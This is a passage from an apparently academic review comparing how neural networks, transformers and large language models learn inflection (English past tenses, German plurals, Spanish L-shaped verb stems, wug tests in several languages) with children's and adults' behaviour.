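The training also has to resemble childhood in a few respects. The mix of regular and irregular verbs must not change partway through, as it did for the 1986 network. Kirov and Cotterell cite a survey which found that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in speech to children stays constant while they learn. The vocabulary should grow, with common words entering first. Because the most common verbs are irregular, irregular verbs make up a large share of the early vocabulary, and that share falls as rarer verbs come in. The mix can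 therefore stay constant in running speech but not among the different verbs the learner knows. The researcher also has to follow verbs one at a time, since average performance can stay level while the model gets worse on some verbs.

Repetition is harder to make realistic. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews attempts to teach grammar to small language models from about as many words as a child hears. Most of the models go through the text three to ten times, whereas a child hears it once. Kirov and Cotterell's network went through its verbs 100 times, so a given pass doesn't correspond to a particular age.

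### Verbs that go back and forth

Kirov and Cotterell trained their network on the same verbs from start to finish. Its accuracy on irregular verbs as a group showed no clear dip, but its answers for some individual verbs switched back and forth. For "cling", it gave "clinged" on the fifth pass through the verbs, "clung" on the 11th, an unchanged "cling" on the 13th and "clinged" again on the 14th, then switched three more times before settling on "clung". For "fly", it had reached "flew" by the 31st pass, but it went back to "flied" three times and once gave a form that rhymes with "play" before settling on "flew" at the 70th. Kirov and Cotterell say these switches are the small dips that Plunkett and Marchman described. They add that not every irregular verb behaved this way, and that they make no strong claim about children.

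Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models*, object that this is oscillation, which they say nobody has reported in children. That claim is too strong, since Brian said "goed" on and off for two months while also saying "went". Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Slaapte or Sliep?*, also cite three older works reporting that children sometimes switch between the right and wrong past tense of the same verb, even within one utterance.

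A better reason for caution is that Kirov and Cotterell list only the form the network produced at each point in training. That form can switch because "clung" and "clinged" have nearly equal probabilities, or because the network has gone from a high probability for one to a high probability for the other. Only the first case would look much like a child who says both forms in one afternoon, and so has both available at once. The probabilities of both forms after each pass through the training data would show which it was.

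Yang and colleagues trained a network of the same design on about 4,900 verb forms in each of English, Dutch and German, and saved a copy after every ten passes. In all three languages, the network's answers for some verbs changed back and forth during training. Working from spelling, it gave "hitted" for "hit" after ten passes, "hit" after 20 and "hitted" after 30, and did not settle on "hit" until the last pass. According to their description, the saved copies inflected verbs held back from training. If so, the network was changing its guess about a new verb rather than losing a form it had learned.

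Yang and colleagues also found over-irregularisation, such as the Dutch "versoor" for "versierde" (decorated), on the model of "verloor" (lost). They report no blends like "ated", though their own examples include "galte" for the German "galt" early in training, which looks like one. When the network repeats the present-tense form, they count that as unlike people, because adults mostly put the regular ending on a verb they don't know. But Berko's children often did the same, as in "yesterday he bod", so the error can still be quite like a four-year-old's.

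Networks can also get worse at a whole group of exceptions even when the mix of training examples stays the same. Sabatelli's networks learned a smooth curve with one stretch shifted upwards by 0.8, and about 15% of the training points lay in that stretch. Early in training, the network learned a shift of about 0.65. The shift then shrank to 0.43 while accuracy on the rest of the curve kept improving, and later grew back towards 0.8. This dip was deeper when exceptions were rarer. It was about 0.5 when they made up 2.5% of the points and almost vanished at 40%. But one of the four curves tested produced practically no dip, and nobody yet knows which features of a problem cause one. The exceptions were also all next to each other on the curve, whereas "go", "see" and "have" have little in common, so it remains open whether the same thing happens with verbs.

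### A vocabulary the size of a child's

The contest that Kodner and Khalifa organised in 2022 came closer to a child's circumstances. The English verbs came from speech to children, including the recordings of Adam and Sarah, and common verbs were more likely to be sampled. Entrants trained their systems on 100 verbs, then on 200 that included the first 100, and so on up to 1,000. The sets of German nouns grew in the same way, up to 600. For Arabic plurals the organisers used newspaper text, because the available recordings of speech to children lacked the necessary annotation.

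Three teams entered. The University of Zurich's system rewrites a word letter by letter, copying, inserting, deleting or replacing. The other two were transformers. Düsseldorf's padded its training list with artificial words, and Ohio State's received, along with each word, another word already inflected as an example. The test had 600 English verbs, 43 of them irregular, and the table gives the percentage of errors of each type:

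| System | Verbs in training | Irregular verbs regularised | Regular verbs made irregular | Regular verbs turned into nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 100 | 88 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Zurich | 1,000 | 84 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Düsseldorf | 100 | 58 | 14.9 | 21.2 |
| Düsseldorf | 1,000 | 77 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Ohio State | 100 | 53 | 15.4 | 5.4 |
| Ohio State | 1,000 | 88 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Kodner and Khalifa credit all three systems for overregularising, as children do, but fault them for also making regular verbs irregular. Children make the second error about 0.2% of the time, so even the lowest rate among the systems after 1,000 verbs is eight times too high. Every system extended "keep"–"kept" to verbs like "beep", giving "bept". Ohio State's system gave "whought" for "whizzed", and Zurich's gave "spake" for "spiked".

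The balance between the two kinds of error depends on whether they are compared as totals or as rates. After 1,000 verbs, the Zurich system had regularised 36 irregular verbs and made 14 regular ones irregular, a ratio of less than three to one. Children's errors lean much further towards the regular ending. But the test had 557 regular verbs, 13 times the number of irregular ones, so the system had far more chances to make a regular verb irregular. It regularised 84% of the irregular verbs and made 2.5% of the regular ones irregular, a ratio of more than thirty to one.

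The test verbs never appeared in the training lists, so the systems had not learned "went" before they produced "goed". They were regularising new verbs, as English speakers of any age would. This makes the contest a good test of what a small vocabulary teaches a model about new words, but it can't show a model getting wrong a form it had already learned. It also explains how people read the same results in opposite ways. Yang and colleagues say the 2022 systems regressed as children do, while Kodner and colleagues found no evidence of U-shaped learning in them. The Düsseldorf system got four of the 43 irregular verbs right after training on 100 verbs, three after 500 and one after 1,000. Its score fell and did not recover, but the few correct answers were lucky guesses.

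The systems also learned faster than children do. After training on 100 verbs, Zurich's system already inflected 99% of the regular test verbs correctly. Adam and Sarah had used 300 to 350 different verbs by the age of three, which is about when children start to treat -ed as a general rule. Yet no system did better than adding -ed to every verb, which would have scored 92.8%. The best entry scored 91.2%, even when the organisers forgave certain spelling mistakes.

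The Zurich system began using German plural endings in roughly the order children do. Children use -e, -(e)n and the bare plural once they know about 100 words, and -er and -s reliably by about 500. The system never produced -er or -s after 200 nouns and began to after 600, though still too rarely. Its mistakes were less childlike. Children most often overuse -(e)n, then -e, but after 600 nouns the system wrongly gave -e 47 times and -(e)n only nine times.

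The systems' errors differed most clearly from children's in Arabic. Some Arabic nouns add an ending in the plural, and others change their stem, as when "kitab" (book) becomes "kutub". Palestinian children in an earlier study overused the endings, mostly the feminine one, and rarely invented a stem change. About half of each system's errors in the contest were wrong stem changes. The children spoke a dialect, while the systems learned the written standard language, which has virtually no native speakers. Kodner and Khalifa still expect both varieties to share the same kinds of pattern.

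Because every child hears a different sample of words, Kodner and colleagues drew five different vocabularies for each language in their 2023 study. Accuracy varied by five or six points between samples, enough to change the ranking of closely matched systems. The best system's Arabic plurals improved steadily, without the two dips that the Palestinian children had shown. In English, according to Kodner and colleagues' poster on the same study, that system's error rate wavered as the vocabulary grew but never showed a developmental regression. Their transformer did worse, and most of its errors were over-irregularisations or forms no child would produce.

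### A learner with a threshold

In 2021, Caleb Belth and colleagues used growing vocabularies from child-directed speech, a method Kodner and Khalifa later borrowed. Belth and colleagues also created the program, already discussed for German plurals, that divides a vocabulary into smaller groups until a rule passes the Tolerance Principle.

Under the Tolerance Principle, children should start making errors like "goed" only once -ed has few enough exceptions among the verbs they know. For a child who knows 300 to 350 verbs, the limit is about 52 to 59 irregular verbs, so a researcher can check the prediction against the child's vocabulary. The principle doesn't predict how often the errors occur. A program with a perfect memory would never say "goed" once it had stored "went", so the error rates of 2.5% or 8% found in children must have another cause, such as the weak memories in Marcus and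 colleagues' account.

Belth and colleagues reported that their program, trained on speech to children, showed patterns known from children's development, including in German plurals, and that its responses to invented words were closer to people's than those of neural networks were. Payne and Kodner, two of the networks' most persistent critics, helped build the program. Nobody entered it, or any other system that treats regular and irregular words separately, in the 2022 contest. The contest results therefore show the networks' faults, but not that a learner with rules avoids them on the same test.

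### Persistent failure or partial success

These results became part of a larger dispute in 2023. Steven Piantadosi argued that large language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language, which holds that children can learn a language from little evidence only because they are born with limits on the grammars they consider. Piantadosi wrote that the models succeed although their design is relatively unconstrained. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied that four decades of networks have persistently failed to reproduce children's errors. They say that networks depend too much on frequency, do not regress where children do, and over-irregularise too often compared with how often they overregularise. Because these faults have persisted despite large improvements in accuracy, they suspect that networks as a class share them.

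Kirov and Cotterell, and Yang and colleagues, interpret similar results as a partial success. Without any built-in rules, their networks regularise irregular verbs, switch back and forth between forms of the same verb and produce few blends. Yang and colleagues warn against too much optimism, so the two camps disagree more about what to expect next than about the findings.

Of the three complaints, over-irregularisation has the best support, since it appeared in every system in the 2022 contest, in Ma and Gao's transformers and in Yang and colleagues' Dutch and German verbs. The complaint about frequency fits the recurrent network that gave -e to nearly every strange German noun. The complaint about regression is the weakest, because the 2022 test could not have detected a child's kind of regression, and Sabatelli's curves show that a network can regress with a fixed mix.

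The two sides also disagree about what a failure proves. Piantadosi endorses the view that a success is more informative, because one successful network shows that the thing can be done, whereas a failure may only reflect the state of the technology. Kodner, Payne and Heinz take the opposite view. They argue that networks often pass tests by shortcuts, and that even a real success would not show that people work the same way, just as a digital clock and an analogue clock can look identical from the outside. A failure, they say, at least rules out that model in that setting. They concede that it can't rule out networks in general, so they base their suspicion of the whole class on the long run of failures. That is a fair way to argue, but a run of failures is weaker evidence if most of the networks were small, had similar designs and learned from bare lists of word pairs. Piantadosi's claim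 was about models that learn from running text.

### Language models at saved stages of training

The developers of Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models, have published copies of the models saved at successive stages of training. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) used these copies in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* to study when inflection appears. They wrote 32 pairs of right and wrong endings for short phrases, such as "I love books" and "I love book", and calculated the probability each model assigned to each ending at each stage.

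The Pythia models began to give the right forms higher probability than the wrong ones before about 100 million tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). This advantage levelled off between one and ten billion tokens, when the right form was roughly 30 to 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The models' internal representations of the same words settled later. By Kodner, Payne and Heinz's estimate, a child hears at most about ten million words a year, so even 100 million tokens may correspond to several years of listening. The advantage also levelled off in OLMo 3, but its published copies start too late in training to show the advantage beginning. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2022) had found that language models improve on related kinds of grammar together, notably those involving word forms.

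Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used only real words, for both right and wrong answers. They compared "mice" with "mouse" and "written" with "wrote", never with "mouses" or "writed". The study therefore shows when the models learn which form a sentence needs, but not whether they overregularise on the way. Some of the scores also reflect common word sequences more than grammar. After "This book is", the models preferred "my" to "mine", probably because "is my" is so frequent. The one result the researchers call U-shaped compares models of different sizes. On a single test phrase, two smaller Pythia models and the largest one favoured the right word, while one of intermediate size did not. These are separate models at the end of training, so the result doesn't show a model learning a form and then losing it.

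A direct test would compare the probabilities that each saved copy of the model gives to the correct and overregularised forms of each verb, such as "went" and "goed", in sentences that call for the past tense. It would also have to count how often the overregularised forms occur in the training text up to that point, because the model may have been trained on an error before producing it.

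## Spanish verb stems, a pattern that models extend more readily than people

When networks over-irregularise, they extend minor patterns further than children do. They also extend a pattern in Spanish verb stems further than adults do, and some linguists think adults no longer extend this pattern at all.

### A stem shared by "pongo" and the subjunctive

Spanish has two sets of present-tense forms. The indicative states facts, and the subjunctive follows expressions of wish, doubt or necessity, as in "es necesario que pongas" (it's necessary that you put). These are the forms of "poner" (to put):

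| | Indicative | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| I | pongo | ponga |
| you | pones | pongas |
| he or she | pone | ponga |
| we | ponemos | pongamos |
| you (plural) | ponéis | pongáis |
| they | ponen | pongan |

In the present tense of "poner" (to put), the stem "pong-" appears in all six subjunctive forms and in "pongo", while the other five forms have "pon-". "Decir" (to say) works the same way, with "digo" and "diga" but "dices". Linguists call this the L-shaped pattern because the cells that share a stem form a rough L in a conjugation table. No shared meaning explains the grouping. "Pongo" and "pongas" differ in both person and mood, yet they share a stem that "pones" lacks, even though "pones" has the same mood as "pongo" and the same person as "pongas".

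A sound change originally caused the pattern. In -er and -ir verbs, the endings of the L-shaped forms begin with "o" or "a" and the others mostly with "e" or "i", which once altered the consonant before them. That process died out long ago, but speakers went on to extend the pattern to verbs that the sound change had never affected, such as the Portuguese verb for "to hear", with the stems "ouç-" and "ouv-". Today few Spanish verbs follow the pattern, but those that do are very common.

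### How seldom speakers extended it

Nevins, Rodrigues and Tang (2015), in *The rise and fall of the L-shaped morphome*, tested whether speakers of Portuguese, Italian and Spanish still apply the pattern to new verbs. A morphome is a grouping of forms that neither meaning nor sound explains. The Spanish experiment had 107 participants and used 30 nonce verbs, 15 with two stems and 15 with only one.

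Participants read a short text containing two forms of a verb and filled in a third. In one text, "you" *llutes* with the right hand only, "I" *lluso* with either hand, and the missing word is the subjunctive in "it is necessary that you ___ with both". A speaker who follows the L-shaped pattern takes the stem of *lluso* and writes *llusas*, while one who follows *llutes* writes *llutas*. Other participants saw an indicative and a subjunctive form, such as *llutes* and *llusas*, and supplied the "I" form, which would be *lluso* under the pattern and *lluto* otherwise.

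Nevins and colleagues kept the 1,539 answers that were in the right tense, person and mood and used one of the two stems on offer. Of the 107 speakers, 77 mostly chose the stem that breaks the pattern, and most answers for each of the 15 verbs used that stem. On average, speakers chose it about twice as often as the stem that follows the pattern. The results were similar for Portuguese (163 of 249 speakers) and Italian (98 of 135).

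One explanation is that people like forms with the same person or mood to share a stem, as with "llutes" and "llutas", which are both "you" forms. To test this, the researchers asked some of the Spanish speakers for a "he or she" subjunctive, which differs in person from both of the forms given. People still avoided the stem of the "I" form. Nevins and colleagues suggest that speakers may have learned not to rely on the "I" form to predict the rest of a verb, since it is so often irregular, or may group "you" with "he" and "she" as people other than the speaker.

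They conclude that Spanish speakers memorise verbs like "poner" much as the dual-route account says English speakers memorise "bled". They attribute the pattern's decline to type frequency. The verbs that follow the pattern belong to the -er and -ir classes, and in historical texts from the 1500s onwards the -ar class has grown faster than the other two. This trend fits their explanation, but over five centuries it could also have other causes.

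### What transformers learned from real verbs

Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2024), in *Frequency matters*, trained small transformers on real Spanish verbs. The task was close to the one in the human experiment, which Tang had also worked on. The network received two forms of a verb, spelled out by sound and labelled for person, number and mood, along with the label of a third form that it had to produce.

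There were three training mixes, in which verbs with the L-shaped pattern made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the total. Each mix drew on 333 verbs, about 70% of them for training. The 10% mix is closest to real Spanish, where by the researchers' count the share is 6%. They trained 12 copies of the network on each mix and tested them on real verbs that they had held back:

| Share of L-shaped verbs in training | Regular verbs right | L-shaped verbs right |
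|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 37% |
| 50% | 55% | 72% |
| 90% | 24% | 89% |

The networks could therefore learn the pattern, and with equal numbers of each verb type they did better on the L-shaped verbs than on the regular ones. But their 62% accuracy on regular verbs was far below the 99% that Kirov and Cotterell's network reached in English. The Spanish networks had learned from fewer than 250 verbs, while an adult knows thousands.

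### The same networks on invented verbs

In *Evaluating the cognitive reality of Spanish irregular morphomic patterns*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2025) then gave these networks the 15 nonce verbs from the human experiment and counted a stem as correct if it was the one the L-shaped pattern requires. The networks scored 52% after training on the 10% and 50% mixes and 57% after training on the 90% mix, while people scored 16%.

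The 2025 study's figure for people is lower than the third implied by the original experiment. The study mentions only about 750 human responses, roughly half the original number, so the difference may come from its method of counting. On either figure, people chose the pattern less often than the networks did.

The researchers describe the networks as leaning towards the pattern and conclude that it is more productive in the models than in people. The comparison is correct, but the lean is slight. A network that copied one of the two given stems at random would score 50%, and two of the three mixes gave scores barely above that. Most of the gap therefore comes from people's strong preference for the other stem.

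The networks' preferences for particular verbs also had little in common with people's. Across the 15 verbs, Spearman's correlation with people was 0.25 for the 10% mix and close to zero for the other two, and none of these correlations was statistically reliable. Some preferences reversed from one mix to another. For example, the networks favoured the L-shaped stem for the nonce verb "gamafo" after the 10% mix and the other stem after the 50% mix. The networks trained on the 10% and 50% mixes gave more L-shaped answers for nonce verbs that sounded more like real L-shaped verbs, as an analogical account predicts. The researchers found no such effect in people, but the human data were much sparser, so a real effect could have gone undetected.

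### Five designs and the same human answers

In February 2026 the same three researchers published *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, which tests whether a different design would help. A transformer has no built-in sense of order, so designers add a signal to each symbol that marks its position. The 2025 networks treated a grammatical label such as "first person singular indicative" like any letter and gave it a position too. Three of the five new designs give every label the same position, so that a label means the same thing wherever it appears in the input. The other two keep ordinary positions.

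The change helped with real verbs. After training on the 10% mix, the three designs with fixed label positions gave the right stem for 68% to 75% of unseen L-shaped verbs, compared with 57% and 40% for the other two. When the researchers sorted the 12 present-tense forms into two groups by how well the networks did on each, the groups for these three designs matched the L-shaped pattern exactly.

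For the nonce verbs, the follow-up puts people at 33%. The table shows how often each group used the stem that the pattern requires:

| | All forms, 10% mix | All forms, 90% mix | "I" form, 10% mix | Subjunctive, 10% mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two designs with ordinary label positions | 48–49% | 37–42% | 47–50% | 47–50% |
| Three designs with fixed label positions | 43–44% | 32–37% | 0–4% | 79–88% |
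| People (no training mix) | 33% | | 37% | 27–29% |

Every design scored higher than people after training on the 10% mix, but every design's score fell as the share of L-shaped verbs in training rose to 90%. This is the opposite of what type frequency would suggest. The 2025 study had found a small rise, from 52% to 57%, so the two studies do not settle how the mix affects new verbs. *Frequency matters* suggests that scores may have fallen because its networks relied more on memorisation as the share of L-shaped verbs grew. Memorising how "pon-" becomes "pong-" does little to help a network with "llut-" and "llus-".

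### Why a higher score counts as a failure

In these studies, "accuracy" on nonce verbs means agreement with the L-shaped pattern, but the standard for a model is what people do. People follow the pattern 33% of the time, so a network that follows it 49% of the time is 16 points too high, which is as large an error as following it 17% of the time would be.

A model's average can also match the human average for the wrong reasons. After training on the 90% mix, the three designs with fixed label positions scored 32% to 37%, almost exactly the human figure. But unlike any Spanish speaker, these networks had seen nine L-shaped verbs for every regular one, and the networks trained on that mix got only 24% to 29% of real regular verbs right.

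When each form is scored separately, the two designs with ordinary label positions used the pattern about half the time whichever form they had to produce, as random copying would. The other three nearly always followed the pattern in the subjunctive and almost never in the "I" form, whereas people followed it somewhat more often in the "I" form than in the subjunctive.

A generalisation based on mood, as the researchers describe it, explains only half of the pattern. When the networks had to produce a subjunctive, both of the forms they received were indicative, so they could not use mood to choose a stem, yet they still copied the stem of the "I" form. They seem to have learned that the subjunctive takes its stem from the "I" form but not that the "I" form takes its stem from the subjunctive, though they had learned both for real verbs.

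### Whether the human test was fair

The conclusion against the models depends on the human experiment. Cappellaro, Dumrukcic and colleagues (2023), in *The cognitive reality of morphomes. Evidence from Italian*, object that participants may not have realised that forms like "lluso" and "llutes" belonged to one verb, because the instructions never said so. Nevins and colleagues had foreseen this problem and relied on the 15 one-stem verbs to make the connection clear. If some participants did see two verbs, the texts could have pushed them towards either stem. In one text, "I" *mifo* disastrously, "you" *mipes* well, and the hope is that a son will do it like "you", which favours the stem of "mipes". In the text about hands, the person who uses either hand is the one who *lluso*, which favours the L-shaped stem.

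The networks did not have this problem because their input marked both forms as belonging to the same verb. They also had no text to interpret.

Another objection is that the consonant changes were unfamiliar. Nevins and colleagues deliberately used changes that do not exist in Spanish, such as "t" to "s", so that nobody could simply copy "pongo" or "digo". Cappellaro and colleagues think that speakers may recognise the pattern partly by its resemblance to existing verbs. They also think that verb class matters, since only 17 of 4,822 Italian -are verbs follow the pattern, compared with 504 of 600 -ire verbs. The Italian participants could not always tell the class from the forms they saw, but this is less of a problem in the Spanish examples, because the ending of "llutes" rules out the -ar class.

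Cappellaro and colleagues ran two experiments in Italian. They told participants explicitly that each pair of forms belonged to one verb, showed them a form that revealed the verb's class, and asked them to choose between two answers instead of writing one. Participants preferred the form that fits the pattern, and chose it faster. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues report that 60% of participants favoured it. The preference appeared with consonant changes modelled on real verbs, with unfamiliar ones, and even with pairs of wholly different stems such as "sido" and "egrete". Unfamiliar consonants are therefore probably not the main reason the 2015 participants avoided the pattern. The instructions, the information about class and the choice between two answers all changed at once, so it is hard to say which mattered.

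Speakers could thus know the pattern and recognise it when someone offers it, but rarely produce it unprompted. If Spanish speakers given the Italian test also favoured the pattern 60% of the time, the networks that scored about 50% would be extending it too little. The three designs with fixed label positions would still be wrong, because a speaker who knows the pattern should use it for both the "I" form and the subjunctive.

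The follow-up paper acknowledges that unfamiliar consonants make it hard to tell whether the networks failed on the pattern or on the consonants. Nevins and colleagues had already proposed comparing verbs like "mipo" and "mifes" with ones that closely resemble real verbs, such as "mengo" and "mienes", modelled on "tengo" and "tienes" (I have, you have). This test would help with both people and networks.

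## Large language models and invented words

Nearly all the networks discussed so far learned from lists that pair a word with its inflected forms. A large language model learns by predicting what comes next in running text, with no labels pairing "went" with "go". Its training text is far longer than anything a person could read in a lifetime, and may include grammar books and papers about wug tests. Researchers can type in the question they would put to a person, which makes the test easy to run but the answers harder to interpret.

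### Chunks, prompts and grammar books

Kirov and Cotterell's network read a verb sound by sound, so it could detect that "gleed" ends like "bleed". A large language model instead receives text as tokens, which are chunks that a program has selected because they are frequent. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, keeps "glass" whole but splits "glitter" into "gl" and "itter" and "glisten" into "g" and "listen". Invented words are split just as haphazardly. The made-up Italian word "mesetta" becomes "mes" and "etta", which happens to isolate a real Italian ending, while "silargloipe" becomes "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe".

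Such splits can hide a shared ending. The French verbs "entrons", "portons" and "sortons" all end in -ons, which marks "we", but splitting "entrons" can leave its ending inside the chunk "rons". In an experiment by Haslett that Chen and colleagues cite, language models then misjudged "entrons" as unlike the other two.

It is less clear how much this harms inflection. *YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Alakeel and colleagues on real and invented Arabic roots. In that test, chunks that matched the meaningful parts of words were neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to form words correctly.

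*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* avoids the problem with a token-level wug test, which gives the model each invented word as a single token. The researchers put the token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." and had the model translate it into English. Chinese doesn't distinguish "a" from "an", so the model had to choose. They averaged the results over 500 invented words. The method works for "a" and "an" because the invented word doesn't change. It would be hard to use for "gled", where the model has to change a vowel inside a word it has never seen spelled out.

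A model's answers can also change with the wording of the prompt and from one run to the next, so a score from one prompt and one run is weak evidence about the model. Chen and colleagues asked five models which of two invented Italian words was closer in meaning to a real one, for example whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). They asked each question three times, using a setting meant to keep the answers stable in models that had one. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times for 32% of the items, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. When the prompt told it to answer as a young native speaker of Italian, the figure rose to 60%. Across the five models, however, that instruction did not bring the answers significantly closer to those of real Italians.

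Another hazard is that a model's training data may include the test words. Albright and Hayes's invented verbs have been in print since 2003 along with people's answers, so a model may have been trained on text that gives "scrode" as a possible past tense of "scride". Researchers can invent new words, but once these are published, they may end up in the training data of later models.

A model may also answer from what it has read about grammar, which could in principle include a textbook account of Berko's experiment, whereas a person who says "wugs" draws on habit. By contrast, the test can underrate young children. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) point out in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* that children learn the English plural rule by the age of two but do not answer the wug test reliably until first grade. They attribute this to the demands of learning and using a new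 word in a laboratory. Chatbots have had a great deal of practice at following odd instructions about words, so the test can overrate them.

### ChatGPT in four languages

Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad wug test of ChatGPT in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*. They tested GPT-3.5, the version then in wide use, on English and Tamil past tenses, German plurals and several Turkish verb and noun forms.

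For English, the researchers changed one or two letters in each of 50 short irregular verbs, producing words like "veed". Twenty-eight people supplied past tenses, and the most common answer for every word was regular. For German, a program generated 200 nouns of four to seven letters, and a native speaker gave each one an article and a plural. The researchers dropped the nouns whose plurals clashed with existing words, and 21 people supplied plurals for the remaining 174. The Tamil test had 123 verbs and only five speakers, who often disagreed. Turkish rules allow just one correct form, so one person could provide the answers for all 40 words.

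An answer counted as right if it was among the five that people gave most often or, in Turkish, if it was the single correct form. The researchers compared ChatGPT with five programs trained on lists of inflected words. The table gives the percentage of right answers for three of those programs and for ChatGPT's best and worst prompts. The last row shows how often one speaker's answers matched the other speakers' answers by the same measure.

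| | English | German | Tamil | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that swaps beginnings and endings | 100 | 94 | 61 | 60 |
| Small transformer | 98 | 93 | 63 | 67 |
| Minimal Generalization Learner | 62 | 64 | 49 | 40 |
| ChatGPT, best prompt | 83 | 89 | 43 | 59 |
| ChatGPT, worst prompt | 58 | 85 | 0 | 3 |
| One speaker against the rest | 88 | 88 | 44 | |

The simplest program got a perfect score in English, higher than the average person, which shows how much the measure favours regular answers. If only the most common human answer counts, the program scores 66% and ChatGPT's best prompt 61%. The most common answer was always regular, so many of the program's misses may be differences in spelling, such as whether to double a consonant. The Minimal Generalization Learner may have done badly partly because it worked with sounds while the test used spelling.

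ChatGPT's English score depended heavily on the prompt. The worst prompt was "They wug all the time. In fact, they ___ just yesterday", with the invented verb in place of "wug" and no examples. The best prompt asked directly for the past tense and showed one real verb with its past tense. In Turkish, ChatGPT scored 3% when asked directly without examples and 59% with several. People may need an example too, and the annotators were given one.

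In German, ChatGPT agreed with speakers about as often as they agreed with one another, and Weissweiler and colleagues concluded that it had reached the limit of what the test could measure. But the test counted a match with any of five common answers, so it did not measure whether ChatGPT gave each answer as often as people do. ChatGPT used -en and -s for many nouns to which people mostly gave -e. The annotators' example was "Wug" and "Wugs", which could have pushed them towards -s, yet ChatGPT still used -s more often than they did. The researchers suggest that the model exaggerates endings that are already productive.

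Many of the wrong answers were real words. ChatGPT gave "did" as the past tense of "dedo", "blushed" for "blus" and "fried" for "fride". In German it gave "Ozeane" (oceans) as the plural of "Ozeak". Each answer was the correct form of a different word. Weissweiler and colleagues named this the real word bias. They think that ChatGPT produces whatever form best fits the sentence and the spelling, rather than applying a rule to the stem, so it gives a real word if a common one is close enough. The bias was strongest in English and German. The English items were only a letter or two away from real verbs, which may help explain why ChatGPT did worse in English than in German.

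They also checked whether ChatGPT did worse on words it had to split into more tokens, and found no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the number of tokens is a crude measure of how badly a split cuts across a word's parts.

### Regular plurals in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish

In October 2025, *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* reported a plural test on ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and BERT. Each language had 30 invented nouns, half with two syllables and half with three, and 40 native speakers took the same test. One English item described a "sottle" that appeared in the garden yesterday and another that came today, and the answer had to give the plural. Everyone first saw an example, "glorp" and "glorps".

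Speakers got 84.8% of plurals right in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. Four of the models got every Spanish plural right, and Mistral also got every English one right. BERT failed almost completely in every language, giving answers such as "tree" for the plural of "watellite". BERT is an older model that fills a gap in a sentence, usually with a single token, so it probably had no way to write a new word. When BERT is excluded, models and speakers did not differ significantly overall, but the models did better in English.

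This last result is less favourable to the models than it seems. The researchers accepted only one regular plural per noun, so they counted "sungi" for "sungus" as an error, though speakers who know "fungi" may well offer it. Some other human errors were typing slips or answers like "more" and "yes".

The researchers then asked why models did better in some languages. They rated each language's grammatical complexity by how much it marks with endings and how many distinctions it requires speakers to make. English scored lowest at 0.29, followed by Spanish at 0.41, Catalan at 0.42 and Greek at 0.49. They used the number of speakers as a proxy for the amount of training text, from about 1.5 billion for English and 488 million for Spanish down to 12 million for Greek and 8 million for Catalan. Models were most accurate in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. The number of speakers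 predicted accuracy better than complexity did, with an Akaike score of 277.9 against 290.7, where lower is better. The clearest evidence is that models did much better in Spanish than in Catalan, although the two languages are almost equally complex.

Still, this conclusion about languages is based on only four of them, and almost any property that sets Catalan apart would fit. Number of speakers is also least reliable as a stand-in for training text in Catalan, the language on which the argument most depends. The researchers note that Catalan has a stronger presence online than its number of speakers suggests, yet models did worst in it. Some of the Catalan errors were spelling mistakes, such as "fronjes" for "fronges", which are weak evidence about knowledge of plurals. Dang and colleagues had earlier tested two versions of ChatGPT in six languages and found that the predictability of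 a language's inflected forms mattered, so the question remains open.

### Which scores are out of date

The 2023 English results no longer describe what chatbots do. Weissweiler and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT fell far short of programs built for inflection, but their result was for one model, GPT-3.5, and they warned that it might not hold for others. Two years later, several chatbots did at least as well as people on regular English plurals. None of them replaced an invented noun with a similar real word, although some people did ("computer" for "fomputer"). The scores are not directly comparable, because a plural with one correct answer is easier than a past tense that people disagree about. But the bias towards real words can't be a fixed property of large language models, since these chatbots didn't show it.

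Tests of 2026 models suggest that harder inflection is still a problem, at least for models of moderate size. Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *MORFES*, tested open models on 500 Modern Greek nouns, adjectives and verbs. Some items asked for one form and others for a whole set, such as all six persons of a verb in one tense. Each model first chose among four candidate forms, then separately wrote the forms itself. Qwen3.6-27B chose correctly for 82% of the items but wrote every required form correctly for only 63%. Gemma-4-31B scored 64% and 53%. Meltemi, a small model built for Greek, chose correctly for 77% of the items but wrote correct answers for only 14%. The best writing score was 84%, from a version of Qwen3.6-27B that the researchers had trained further on Greek inflection without using the test words.

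None of these models had more than 32 billion parameters, and none worked through the problem step by step before answering, so the strongest models might score higher. But the results show that a perfect score on plurals like "sunguses" is little evidence of how well a model will do in a language where a verb has around a hundred forms.

Perros and colleagues note that invented words rule out memorisation entirely, but only because they do not exist in the language. They used real Greek words and favoured less common ones, whose forms a model is less likely to have memorised. However, only 224 of the 500 words fell in their low-frequency band, and even a rare word may have appeared in training. A word that occurs once in a million words would appear 10,000 times in ten billion words of Greek, though any one of its forms would be less common. They admit they cannot guarantee the words were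 absent from a model's training text.

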